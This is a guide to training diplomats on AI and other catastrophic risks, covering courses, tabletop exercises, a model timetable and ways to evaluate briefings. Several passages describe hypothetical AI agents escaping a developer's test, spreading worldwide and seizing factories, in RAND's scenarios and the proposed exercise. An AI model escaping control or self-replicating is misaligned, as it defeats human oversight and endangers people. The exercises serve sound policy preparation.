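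DiploFoundation trains diplomats mainly online. Its *From classrooms to workflows* reports 640 participants in 26 courses in 2025 and a 92 per cent completion rate. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs a fellowship for women diplomats. More than 200 people applied for the June edition, which accepted 33 (UNIDIR, 2026).

The Geneva Science Diplomacy Week, which the Geneva foundation GESDA runs for scientists, diplomats and business leaders, is broader than any of these. Heilprin (2025), in *Summary*, describes five days of visits and games on subjects from brain implants to autonomous weapons. The 2026 week opened with a debate on mirror biology, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 2* (2026). Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules.

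The published outlines list topics rather than hours, so the last column of this table is an estimate:

| Programme | Audience | Length | Price | Main content | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute, 2024 | UN missions, over 60 people | One day | Not given | AI primer, risks, governance, UN talks | At most one session in four, plus part of an exercise |
| Clingendael, 2025 | ASEAN officials and diplomats | Four days, online | Not given | Civil and military governance, disinformation, using AI | No separate session |
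| Columbia SIPA and UNITAR, 2027 | Senior officials, academics, companies | One week | $5,395 online, $6,895 in person | Regulation, procurement, disinformation, safety | Part of one topic in six |
| Diplo, 2025 | Diplomats and other professionals | Eight weeks, now moving to four | Varies by course | Diplomacy, digital policy, AI | Not a main theme |
| Science Diplomacy Week, 2025 | 36 scientists, diplomats and others | Five days | Not given | Foresight, neurotechnology, quantum computing | Parts of some sessions |
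| UNIDIR fellowship, 2026 | 33 women diplomats | Five days | Donor-funded | Military AI, law, foresight | Military AI throughout |

None of these outlines covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, which is understandable because missions now need positions on AI and organisers teach what missions request. But a diplomat who follows AI at a small mission in Geneva may also cover the Biological Weapons Convention, and she would benefit from a day of training on both.

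The price and length of a course need checking before booking. Columbia advertises one week in Geneva, while UNITAR's *Executive Programme Series on Negotiation and AI* describes two-week programmes with sessions in New York and says only one is confirmed. If the in-person course lasts five days, it costs about $1,380 a day. Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Essentials Learning Pathway 2026* lists a two-day course on AI governance for 880 Swiss francs, or 440 a day, and anyone posted to Geneva could attend without travelling.

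Some officials don't need a course. The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab offers senior diplomats private round tables, tailored briefings and contact with their peers, according to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*. This suits someone already running a negotiation. By contrast, a specialist programme such as the Arms Control Negotiation Academy can cover bargaining over weapons in much more depth than a general course has time for.

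### Governing AI and using AI

"AI for diplomats" may mean either negotiating rules for AI or using a chatbot to prepare for a meeting, so a foreign ministry can easily send somebody to the wrong course. The Geneva Graduate Institute teaches the two separately. Its February 2026 programme had two days on governance, standards and policy, followed by two on practical AI for diplomats and civil servants, and participants could pay for either.

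Courses on using AI are becoming more common. Frontline Associates charges $240 for nine hours of training for experienced negotiators, and in June 2026 Diplo charged €500 for its AI in Diplomacy course. UNU Macau's *Empowering Diplomats and Chinese Government Officials through AI Training* (2025) reports a day of training in Beijing for about 40 people. These courses can save a busy mission a lot of time, but their graduates may still be unable to tell whether a draft resolution would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic.

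A ministry can tell the two kinds of course apart by asking the organisers what participants will produce. An amended clause or a negotiating position suggests a course on governance, while a set of prompts or a draft speech suggests a course on tools.

Learning to use AI and learning to govern it reinforce each other. Someone who has watched a model invent a quotation will be more careful with a company's claims about reliability. The Simon Institute uses live demonstrations for diplomats, and half an hour of such demonstrations is enough in a governance course. Clingendael included a separate module on using AI in its four-day course, which is reasonable, but a module of that size in a one-day course would leave no room for the treaties or the exercise.

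### Two models for an exercise

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about a race to build advanced AI. Players act as governments, usually the United States and China, and as companies such as Microsoft or Baidu. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers gave it fixed rules at a five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games played over nearly four years. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

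Some patterns recurred across the games. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams stole one another's models or research secrets. Companies sided with their home governments, and the bloc losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Governments reacted slowly. Players found cooperation difficult and usually achieved it only when governments imposed it. Even then, deception was common. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

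These results are better evidence about the game than about the world. Its designers built it around a race, so players were likely to race. They also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The findings come from the memories of three senior facilitators who all co-wrote the paper, although an independent person led the interviews. Trainers can still use the patterns as a list of situations that a diplomat should have practised once.

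*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a shorter exercise from RAND, which takes two hours and is designed for 10 to 16 people who need no preparation. The players form a committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they discuss what to recommend to the president, and then a second briefing tells them how the situation has changed. Notetakers record what the players want to know and which powers or plans they lack. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present.

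In the scenario that Smith and colleagues report, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

Across four runs, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw no way to do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also doubted that the US government could shut down selected systems in an emergency, and wanted a plan written beforehand.

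About a third of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and in one run 11 of the 12 players were analysts, so the findings may not show how a real committee would behave. They do suggest that a diplomat might be asked in a crisis whether the other side was responsible and how anyone knows.

Girven, who works on RAND's exercises in this format, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds. In the scenario described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within a year, while an American company claims to have done so already. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 people about a virus that somebody designed with AI and released by accident. That scenario would suit a course on several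 catastrophic risks because it requires health, arms-control and AI officials to work together.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a European version that used cabinets instead of the National Security Council, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a company's fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded the company, so ministers had to admit their own mistake to act against it. Then an equally capable open-weight rival appeared, and pressure on the company was no longer enough.

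The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold for one. They also had no independent technical advice and had to rely on the developer's account of the danger. Players in the American exercises had felt the same lack of advice. The agreement between the exercises is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND designed all of them and similar scenarios will expose similar gaps. But a small foreign ministry can check for this gap in an afternoon by asking whom it would call for such advice.

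### Building an exercise for diplomats

In RAND's format, players advise one government. Diplomats have to deal with several, so a trainer who borrows the format needs to change the roles. The Global Priorities Project distinguishes three kinds of exercise: talking through a crisis at a table, carrying out some of the actions for real, and deploying people and equipment as in an emergency. It recommends starting with the first. A course for diplomats doesn't need to go further, except that participants should actually write their reports home.

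The objective comes first and should fit in one sentence, for example: "Each delegation will decide what evidence it needs before blaming another state, and will try to agree on a rule for reporting AI incidents." Designers can cut anything in the scenario that doesn't serve this objective.

Fifteen people can role-play in five teams of three. Two teams represent rival states with leading AI companies, two represent states with none, and one represents a developer. Each state's team has an ambassador, a technical adviser and an official in the capital, who sits in another room and knows only what the ambassador writes. This tests how well ambassadors report home, so the course doesn't need a separate lesson on reporting.

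Participants should usually represent a country other than their own. In GESDA's game about a ransomware attack on brain implants, most people took roles far from their own work. A Spanish participant who played a foreign minister said, "It is so complicated to manage your delegation". Playing another country also keeps a serving diplomat from appearing to state her government's position. But players need help with unfamiliar roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. A one-page sheet with the team's interests, its instructions and one concession it must not make is usually better than a long biography.

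| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator explains the rules and players read their role sheets |
| 10–20 | An expert reports that software has failed at ports in two countries, and each rival state suspects the other |
| 20–45 | Delegations negotiate a joint statement, and at minute 35 the ambassadors report to their capitals |
| 45–50 | The developer admits that one of its agents escaped from a test two weeks earlier, and police find criminals running copies of it |
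| 50–80 | Delegations revise the statement and negotiate a reporting rule |
| 80–90 | Ambassadors send a final report and the chair reads out any agreed text |
| 90–120 | Debrief |

New information should overturn an assumption. If the second message only reported more port closures, the delegations would carry on as before, a little faster. Here the admission partly clears the rival state, but the developer can't end the crisis alone because criminals have copies. The message also has to arrive after the teams have committed themselves in writing.

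The facilitator keeps time, answers questions about the facts of the scenario and encourages quiet players to speak, since junior diplomats may defer to an ambassador even when the ambassador is playing a technical adviser. The facilitator shouldn't steer the group towards a particular treaty. A trial run with coworkers helps. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario after early runs to sharpen the discussion.

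The debrief deserves a quarter of the time, because that is when players work out why they acted as they did. The facilitator can begin by reading the ambassadors' reports aloud and asking the capitals what they had believed. As in RAND's exercises, players then reconsider their first decisions and ask what governments could have done a year earlier. In 2025, GESDA made a valuable addition by having players meet, after the game, diplomats from Chile, Greece, Singapore and Switzerland who had just led a real UN resolution on neurotechnology (GESDA, *Day 2*, 2025).

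The facilitator should also tell participants what the scenario assumed. The agents escape in every run of RAND's exercise because RAND wrote it that way, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely an escape is. After two hours in a vivid simulation of a disaster, participants may well overestimate the disaster's probability, and it is much harder to show that the experience improves their later decisions.

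### A one-day timetable

This timetable fits a unit inside a longer security course, or a free-standing day for permanent missions:

| Time | Minutes | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 | Participants name a text or decision they will face within three months |
| 9:20 | 60 | How developers build, test and release frontier AI, with a live demonstration |
| 10:20 | 15 | Break |
| 10:35 | 50 | How AI could cause a catastrophe, and why experts disagree about the odds |
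| 11:25 | 35 | Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other risks, and where AI affects them |
| 12:00 | 60 | Lunch |
| 13:00 | 40 | Treaties, forums and verification, taught through one outbreak |
| 13:40 | 30 | In pairs, participants amend a weak clause |
| 14:10 | 15 | Break |
| 14:25 | 120 | Exercise and debrief |
| 16:25 | 30 | Each participant writes 150 words for the capital, and a neighbour checks them for accuracy |
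| 16:55 | 20 | Participants return to the text from the morning and write down one thing they will do |

The two sessions on catastrophic risk take 85 of the day's 405 working minutes, about a fifth, and the exercise applies the same material. Participants spend no more than half of the day listening. If the day has to end at lunchtime, the exercise should stay, and participants can read the survey of other risks instead.

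The rooms and staff available limit the size of the class. Each table of 15 needs its own room, a facilitator, an expert and a notetaker, so a class of 60 would need four rooms and twelve staff. An organiser with fewer could invite fewer people, or split the class and repeat the day.

### Practical limits

If diplomatic postings last three years and departures are evenly spread, only a third of the people a mission trains today will still be there in two years. Short courses at regular intervals are therefore more useful than a single large course, whose effect fades quickly. UN Geneva (2025) included a briefing on AI literacy in its introduction for newly arrived diplomats. Participants can also leave their successors a two-page note with the state's position, the next meetings and the names of people who can answer questions. The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab lists preserving knowledge across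 handovers as one of its tasks.

Small missions often have no AI specialist. One diplomat may cover AI along with trade, health and telecommunications, and her ambassador can't spare her for a week. Diplo shortened its courses from eight weeks to four in response to such pressure. In 2025, 64 per cent of its participants came from developing and least developed countries. Organisers can also split the day into three or four short sessions, avoid weeks with major conferences, and teach neighbouring missions together so that they can later share an adviser. A fee of several thousand dollars will exclude many of the missions that need the course most, unless somebody else pays.

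Language also excludes people, since the Columbia and UNITAR programmes require fluent English. The Simon Institute has also taught in French, and Mila's *Diplomacy and AI* describes a workshop in New York for French-speaking diplomats. Translation needs some care because English speakers distinguish AI safety, which includes accidents, from AI security, which concerns attackers, while Spanish normally uses "seguridad" for both and German uses "Sicherheit". Two delegations could therefore agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. A one-page glossary in the participants' languages would prevent some of this, and participants could test it on the clause they amend after lunch.

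Course material on AI also goes out of date within months. The crisis scenario that Smith and colleagues wrote for early 2025 was set in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who uses it now has to change the dates and review the content. Escaped agents were hypothetical for most of those players, but a trainer today can begin with the Medicare incident, which was real though far smaller than the scenario, and ask what would have made it worse.

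It helps to keep two sets of slides. One explains how AI models are trained, what the treaties require and how to read a clause, and may last for years with small corrections. The other covers model names, test results, incidents and upcoming meetings. Each slide in this second set should show the date it was last checked, and the trainer should review the whole set in the week before the course. These checks matter because a participant who finds one outdated claim about AI will have reason to doubt the estimates for pandemics too.

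## Testing whether briefings and training work

A course can be full and popular without reducing any catastrophic risk. To find out whether it reduced risk, an institute has to estimate its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course. That is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened if the diplomats hadn't attended.

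### A ladder of outcomes

The possible outcomes range from attendance to a reduction in risk. Outcomes closer to reducing risk matter more, but they are harder to measure and to attribute to the course.

| Outcome | Possible measure for a course on AI incidents | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 60 diplomats came | Some may have spent the day answering email |
| Satisfaction | 55 would recommend the course | People can enjoy a course and learn little |
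| Knowledge | They can say what 100 failed attacks on a model do and don't prove | They may forget it or never need it |
| Changed belief | They revise their estimate of how many incidents go unnoticed | The new estimate may be worse |
| Changed behaviour | They strengthen a weak clause in a real negotiation | Their capitals may overrule them |
| Changed policy | Their state adopts a rule on reporting incidents | It might have done so anyway, or the rule may not work |
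| Reduced risk | A catastrophe becomes less likely | Nobody can observe this directly |

Fewer people reach each stage between attending a course and using what it taught. Suppose 60 diplomats attend, two thirds of them learn the material, half of those get a chance to use it within a year, and a third of those take the chance. About seven people will have used what they learned, and some of them would have acted the same way without the course.

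A change in belief counts as a success only if the new belief is better founded. For example, a course has succeeded if a diplomat arrives convinced that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 and leaves with a lower, better-founded estimate. An institute that counts only increases in concern is measuring persuasion and will miss results like this.

No evaluation can measure whether a briefing or training course reduced the risk of a catastrophe. If a new policy halved a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would prevent one catastrophe every 2,000 years on average. Evaluators can check that the policy exists and that officials follow it, but they have to rely on an argument about how it lowers the risk.

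### What institutes count

Annual reports tend to be strongest on the most basic measures, such as attendance. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of participants, countries and events, and its leaders write that participants leave "with new perspectives". Supporting that claim about participants' beliefs would require testing them before and after the course. Diplo's 92 per cent completion rate is a little more informative than attendance, since people can easily drop out of an online course, but it doesn't show what they learned.

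The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that brings technology companies and officials together, ran a crisis exercise in the Rocky Mountains in July 2025 for leaders of AI laboratories and former senior officials. In the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), chief executive Philip Reiner writes that the exercise went badly. The industry participants expected the officials to take charge of the AI tools, and the officials replied that industry was supposed to understand the tools. Afterwards the staff wondered whether they had wasted their chance. They were encouraged by the compliments that followed, including one from a laboratory leader who said the event "had a profound influence on the direction of our research".

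The compliment may well be accurate. An evaluator could check by asking which project changed and comparing research plans from before and after July. Without that check, the staff had two conflicting pieces of evidence, their own observation of the exercise and the participants' praise, and only the praise was likely to please donors.

The same think tank also claims much higher-level results. It says its work inspired a page where the AI company Anthropic tracks its voluntary commitments, and that South Korea's AI Safety Institute is using its frameworks to map AI risks. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to check with Anthropic or the Korean institute. A third claim, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is weaker. It presents Congress's interest in paying for school cybersecurity as the result of its campaign, but by its own account it stepped up that campaign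 after Congress had begun signalling that it would reform the relevant fund. The stepped-up campaign therefore can't have prompted the reform, though it may have affected its content.

Three institutes are too few to show what the field does, but the reasons to distrust participants' praise apply beyond them. Participants often write it while the organisers are still in the room, or while hoping for another invitation. They can judge whether a speaker was clear, but they don't know what they would have done without the course. Dissatisfied people also tend to skip the form. If 60 people attend, 25 reply and 23 of those are pleased, the institute can truthfully report 92 per cent satisfaction, even though only 23 of the 60 said they were satisfied.

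### Experiments on officials

Economists have run a few experiments with officials that measure much more than feedback forms do. The most useful is in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), in which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether a 45-minute session could change what Brazilian towns did. They worked with a national confederation of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a session on raising tax revenue and compared them with the 937 who were not invited.

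At the session, a local instructor talked for 30 minutes about letters that remind people to pay their taxes and the trials that had tested them, took questions for 15 minutes and handed out a printed brief. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them.

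About 32 per cent of the towns in the uninvited group used reminders. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points. Tax officials, who had not been at the convention and had less reason to try to please anyone, gave almost the same answers as mayors. The researchers also asked about electronic procurement, which the session had not covered, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the invited towns were just better run or more eager to appear modern.

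The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. About 334 invited mayors attended, so the central estimate implies that the sessions led roughly 34 extra towns to use reminder letters, or about 4 for every 100 invitations. That is still a very good result for 45 minutes of a mayor's time. Hjort and colleagues also concede that the mayors might have responded just as well to somebody who recommended the letters without mentioning any trials.

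In a separate experiment on beliefs, 764 officials, mainly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, and some of them then saw the result of a real study. On average, those who saw it gave the study a weight of about 0.37 and their own prior guess the rest. With that weight, an official who expected a gain of 20 points and read that the study had found 10 would lower the estimate to 16.3. About a quarter did not change their estimate at all, and 15 per cent moved away from the study's result, though the rough scale on which they answered may account for some of this.

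The officials paid attention to the size of a study, but not enough. In the standard model of rational learning, a person's weight on a study, *w*, should satisfy

*w* / (1 − *w*) ∝ *n*

where *n* is the number of people in the study. Someone who gives a small study a weight of 0.2 should give one 10.9 times as large a weight of about 0.73. That was the difference in size between the studies from Colombia and Jamaica, but the officials' average ratio was only 1.8 instead of 10.9. At that rate the weight would rise from 0.2 to just 0.31.

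Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found something similar when they gave people at a World Bank workshop on evaluation a hypothetical study and asked how it changed their views. Hjort and colleagues report that the median participant gave the study a weight of 0.5, many did not change their views at all, and the group paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news. The Brazilian officials showed no clear sign of this, so it may not be a general trait of policymakers.

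Officials often don't act on the results of even their own trials. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 US cities had tested changes to their messages to residents, with help from a national team of behavioural scientists. The cities later adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases, and strong results did not make adoption much more likely. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. An improvement to an existing letter stays in use by default, but somebody has to decide to send a new letter again.

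### What carries over to rare catastrophes

Some of these findings should apply to catastrophic risks. Officials will give up time to hear about research, and a short session can affect decisions more than a year later. It helps if the host is an organisation they already trust. The American result supports attaching a new proposal to something the ministry does anyway, such as the next revision of its risk register or a clause in a text already under negotiation. Officials respond weakly to sample size, so briefers can't assume that a minister will distinguish a survey of 30 experts from one of 3,000 without an explanation.

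Other features of the Brazilian experiment made success unusually easy. Reminder letters are cheap, and several earlier trials had shown that they work. A mayor can order them on her own, and the extra revenue arrives while she is still in office. A diplomat who wants a rule on AI incidents needs her capital's approval and then other countries' votes, and nobody can show her trials in which such a rule prevented a catastrophe. Brazil also has thousands of towns, whereas the world has fewer than 200 foreign ministries, so no experiment on national governments could be nearly as large.

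The results most likely to carry over are therefore those about modest, concrete steps. It is reasonable to expect that a good session could get some ministries to give AI companies an emergency contact. The Brazilian experiment is much weaker evidence that a session could lead a government to support a treaty.

The evidence for AI risk itself is thin. As of 2026, there is no well-known randomised trial of a briefing or course on AI risk for officials or legislators, and possibly nobody has run one. The closest study is a survey of the public, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares people's opinions before and after an event at Harvard University. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it.

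This shows that an event can change newcomers' views on the day, but the audience was unusual. Afterwards, 96 per cent of the audience agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll and about 40 per cent in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. Confidence also rose among people whose estimates hadn't changed. Some of them may have learned good reasons for their old view, but others may only have felt better informed after listening to experts.

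Before-and-after surveys have another problem over longer periods, because opinions can change without any course. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local policymakers' support for regulating AI rose significantly between 2022 and 2023. An institute that had briefed these officials between the two surveys might easily have credited its briefings with the whole increase. But public concern about AI also grew over that period, and only a comparison with similar officials who missed the briefings could have separated the two causes.

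### Did an exercise buy the smallpox vaccine?

The best-known success story in this field is an exercise that, according to the Global Priorities Project, helped lead the US to buy smallpox vaccine for every citizen in 2002. The project did not name the exercise, but it probably meant Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, an account by one of the organisers, describes former senior officials playing members of the National Security Council during a secret smallpox attack.

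Vaccine was at the heart of the story. By the 13th day of the imaginary epidemic there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the country was running out of doses, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). A few months later the government ordered vaccine for everybody. Put like that, the exercise looks decisive, but the full sequence is less flattering to it:

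| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) order 40 million doses for delivery by 2004 |
| 22–23 June 2001 | Dark Winter |
| By mid-August 2001 | Former senator Sam Nunn describes the exercise to a House hearing |
| 11 September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington |
| September 2001 | The CDC increase their order to 54 million doses and move delivery to late 2002 |
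| October 2001 | Anthrax attacks; the health secretary announces a plan to buy vaccine for every American |
| 28 November 2001 | The government signs a contract for another 155 million doses |

The date in the usual version is wrong, since the government placed the big order in 2001 for delivery in 2002. The contract cost $428 million, according to *Acambis/Baxter will produce 155 million doses by end of 2002* (2001), a press release from the US health department (HHS). HHS (2001) expected a total of 286 million doses, made up of 155 million from the new contract, the CDC's 54 million, and 77 million that researchers thought they could make by diluting 15.4 million old doses. The government had already been slowly rebuilding its stock for nine months before the Dark Winter exercise.

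The timing suggests that the attacks were the main cause. No large new order is on record for the 80 days between the exercise and 11 September, although Cole (2001) noted in *Terrorism* that Congress had heard about the results by mid-August. The contract for 155 million doses came 78 days after 11 September, and CNN's *Acambis wins smallpox order* (2001) linked it to the hijackings and to five deaths from anthrax. The timing is not conclusive, because governments buy slowly. The department also gave only the month in which the CDC began to renegotiate its order, so this may have happened before 11 September.

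The anthrax letters don't explain why officials focused on smallpox, however. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and smallpox vaccine doesn't protect against it. Something else must have directed their attention to smallpox, and the exercise is a more likely explanation. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes of Dark Winter and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reports that Randall Larsen, who had taken part in the exercise, briefed Cheney at the White House while carrying a vial of fine powder that no security officer had asked about.

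But others were also drawing attention to the threat of smallpox. In June 2001, the month of the exercise, the government's vaccine advisers issued guidance on the possible use of smallpox as a weapon, according to the National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*. D. A. Henderson, who had led the global campaign to eradicate the disease, published a warning about bioterrorism in 1999 and was running the health department's preparedness office by November 2001.

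Most likely, the attacks made a huge purchase possible, and Dark Winter helped make smallpox vivid to people who suddenly had the will and the money to act. The government would probably have bought a great deal of vaccine even if the exercise had never taken place, but without the attacks it would probably have kept to its slower schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that after the attacks the chance of a purchase on this scale was 80 per cent without the exercise and 90 per cent with it. The exercise would then deserve credit for adding 10 percentage points to that chance rather than for all 286 million doses, which would still be an excellent result for a two-day event.

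The September and October 2001 papers in which officials decided how many doses to buy would be better evidence, but they may not be public. The National Academies found little information on how the most senior government officials made even the later decision about whom to vaccinate.

### Tracing influence without an experiment

An institute that wants to trace its own influence should have its staff write a dated note before they give advice, recording what they expect to change, by when, and how likely the change would be without them. They might write, "By June 2027 the ministry will have asked at least two AI companies about activity on government systems. We put this at 30 per cent if we brief the minister and 10 per cent if we don't." Somebody outside the team should keep the note so that nobody can revise it in hindsight. If the staff thought a change was 90 per cent likely without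 them, they should claim very little credit when it happens.

The next step is to compare drafts, which works best if the advice contained something distinctive. Suppose a draft says that developers should inform other states of serious AI incidents, and an institute proposes adding a 72-hour deadline and a duty to search old records for unnoticed incidents. The final text includes the deadline but not the duty. This is weak evidence that the institute influenced the text, because the EU's data protection law already has a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, and the drafters could easily have taken the number from there. The duty to search records would have been much better evidence, because few others were likely to suggest it.

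Finding a distinctive proposal in the text is stronger evidence that the advice had an effect than finding a common phrase. If the institute initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its advice affected the text, the odds are 1 to 4. A distinctive proposal might have a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the advice had an effect and a 5 per cent chance if it had none. Finding it multiplies the odds by 12, to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A common phrase might have a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the advice had an effect and a 40 per cent chance if it had none. Finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to about 27 per cent. The British government's use of "whole of society", which it had adopted before the Lords committee reported, is evidence of this weaker kind.

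Interviews can supply the missing evidence if someone outside the institute conducts them, because officials are polite to people who may brief them again. The interviewer can begin with an open question, such as "How did the deadline get into the text?", and mention the institute only at the end. If an official brings up the briefing unprompted, that is stronger evidence that it mattered. The interviewer should also speak to officials who missed the briefing or argued against the change, and ask everyone for emails or drafts, because memories of who suggested what are unreliable after a year. CSER's account of its own policy work, which relied on its staff, would have been more convincing with a few such interviews.

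The evaluator then has to look just as thoroughly for rival causes. Common ones are a scandal, an election, a request from an ally, another organisation with the same proposal, and an official who already wanted the change. Each should leave different evidence. If an ally's request explains a new policy, there should be a letter or a meeting shortly before it, and other countries that received the same request may have adopted the policy at the same time. If the briefing explains it, similar ministries that had no briefing should have adopted the policy later or not at all. Such comparisons are rarely conclusive, but an institute that has looked for three rival explanations and found little support for them has a much stronger case that its briefing mattered than one that lists only its own meetings.

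### A trial that a small institute could afford

Courses are easier to test than briefings because they involve more people and organisers can repeat them. An organiser with 60 applicants and room for 30 has to run the course twice to teach everyone. If a random draw decides who goes first, the group still waiting shows what would have happened without the course.

| When | Early group (30 diplomats) | Late group (30 diplomats) |
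|---|---|---|
| Week 0, before the draw | Knowledge test and drafting task | The same |
| Week 1 | Course | Normal work |
| Week 3 | New test and drafting task | The same |
| Month 6 | Follow-up interview | The same |
| Month 7 | Nothing further | Course |

The knowledge test might have 20 questions on material that matters in a negotiation, such as what a developer can still do after publishing a model's weights. It should also include claims that exaggerate the danger, so that a participant can't score well just by choosing the most alarming answer.

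In the drafting task, each diplomat gets 30 minutes to strengthen a weak clause she hasn't seen before. Two specialists mark every draft out of 100 without knowing who wrote it, which group the author was in, or whether she wrote it before or after the course. They give marks for saying who must act and by when, defining the key terms, and providing a way to detect a breach. If the two markers often disagree by 30 points, the marking scheme needs revising before the trial begins.

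At six months, an interviewer who doesn't know which group each diplomat was in asks whether the diplomat has amended a text, questioned a technical claim or consulted a specialist on AI since the course date. The interviewer also asks for a dated example and, where the rules allow, a document. This is the most important result for the institute's purposes, but a small trial measures it worst.

A standard formula shows how small an effect the trial could detect. With *n* people in each group, a test at the usual 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of finding a true difference of about

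2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. With 30 in each group, the result is 0.72. If drafting marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the course would have to raise the average by about 11 points to give the trial a good chance of noticing.

Adjusting for first-round scores lets the trial detect smaller gains, because much of the spread comes from differences people had before the training. If first and second scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment multiplies the smallest detectable difference by √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71, bringing it down to 8 points. If dropouts leave only 24 people in each group, it rises to almost 9. A day of practice on exactly this skill could plausibly produce a gain of that size, so the drafting task is a sensible choice for the main result. The organisers should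 name it as the main result in advance, because three separate tests at the 5 per cent level give about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false success.

At follow-up, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose 6 of the 30 diplomats in the late group report a documented action. The trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if about 16 in the early group did so, a rise from 20 to 54 per cent. If 9 in the early group did so, the increase would be 10 points, but the confidence interval would run from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 32, so the organisers could not say whether the course had changed behaviour.

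Even if everybody attended, a trial would need about 360 people in each group to detect an increase like the one in Brazil, from 32 to 42 per cent. That is twelve courses of 60 people. One institute might need several years to run that many, but several institutes could agree on the same follow-up questions and combine their results. They would also have to publish the trials with disappointing results, or the combined figure would overstate the effect.

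The work for a single trial is manageable. Two rounds of drafts from 60 people, with two markers and ten minutes for each reading, take 40 hours. Sixty follow-up interviews of 20 minutes take another 20 hours. Writing the tests and chasing replies will add to this, but the whole evaluation may still cost less than flying in a few speakers. To avoid spoiling the trial, the organisers should put diplomats from the same mission in the same group, since they will discuss the course, and include only people with at least a year left in their posting. If an important negotiation falls between the two courses, the organisers should move the dates, because it would be wrong to leave half the diplomats unprepared for the sake of a cleaner result.

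A trial of this size would not detect a rare but very large effect. The Global Priorities Project argued that raising attention could be worthwhile if it led even one senior person to make reducing the risk of extinction their mission. If one participant in 200 responds this way, an early group of 30 has only a 14 per cent chance of including one, and her response would hardly change the group's average score. The institute would do better to stay in touch with all its former participants and, when one later does something remarkable, have an independent interviewer ask her why.

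## Persuading funders, and staying independent of them

Few ministries pay for courses, briefings or trials. Many institutes in this field depend on philanthropy, so they have to persuade foundations as well as governments.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) put the combined budgets of the groups that worked on catastrophic risk in general at a few million dollars a year. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two largest, had about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy thought the subject might suit philanthropists because governments and companies may neglect it, but admitted that it did not understand well how more funding would reduce the risk.

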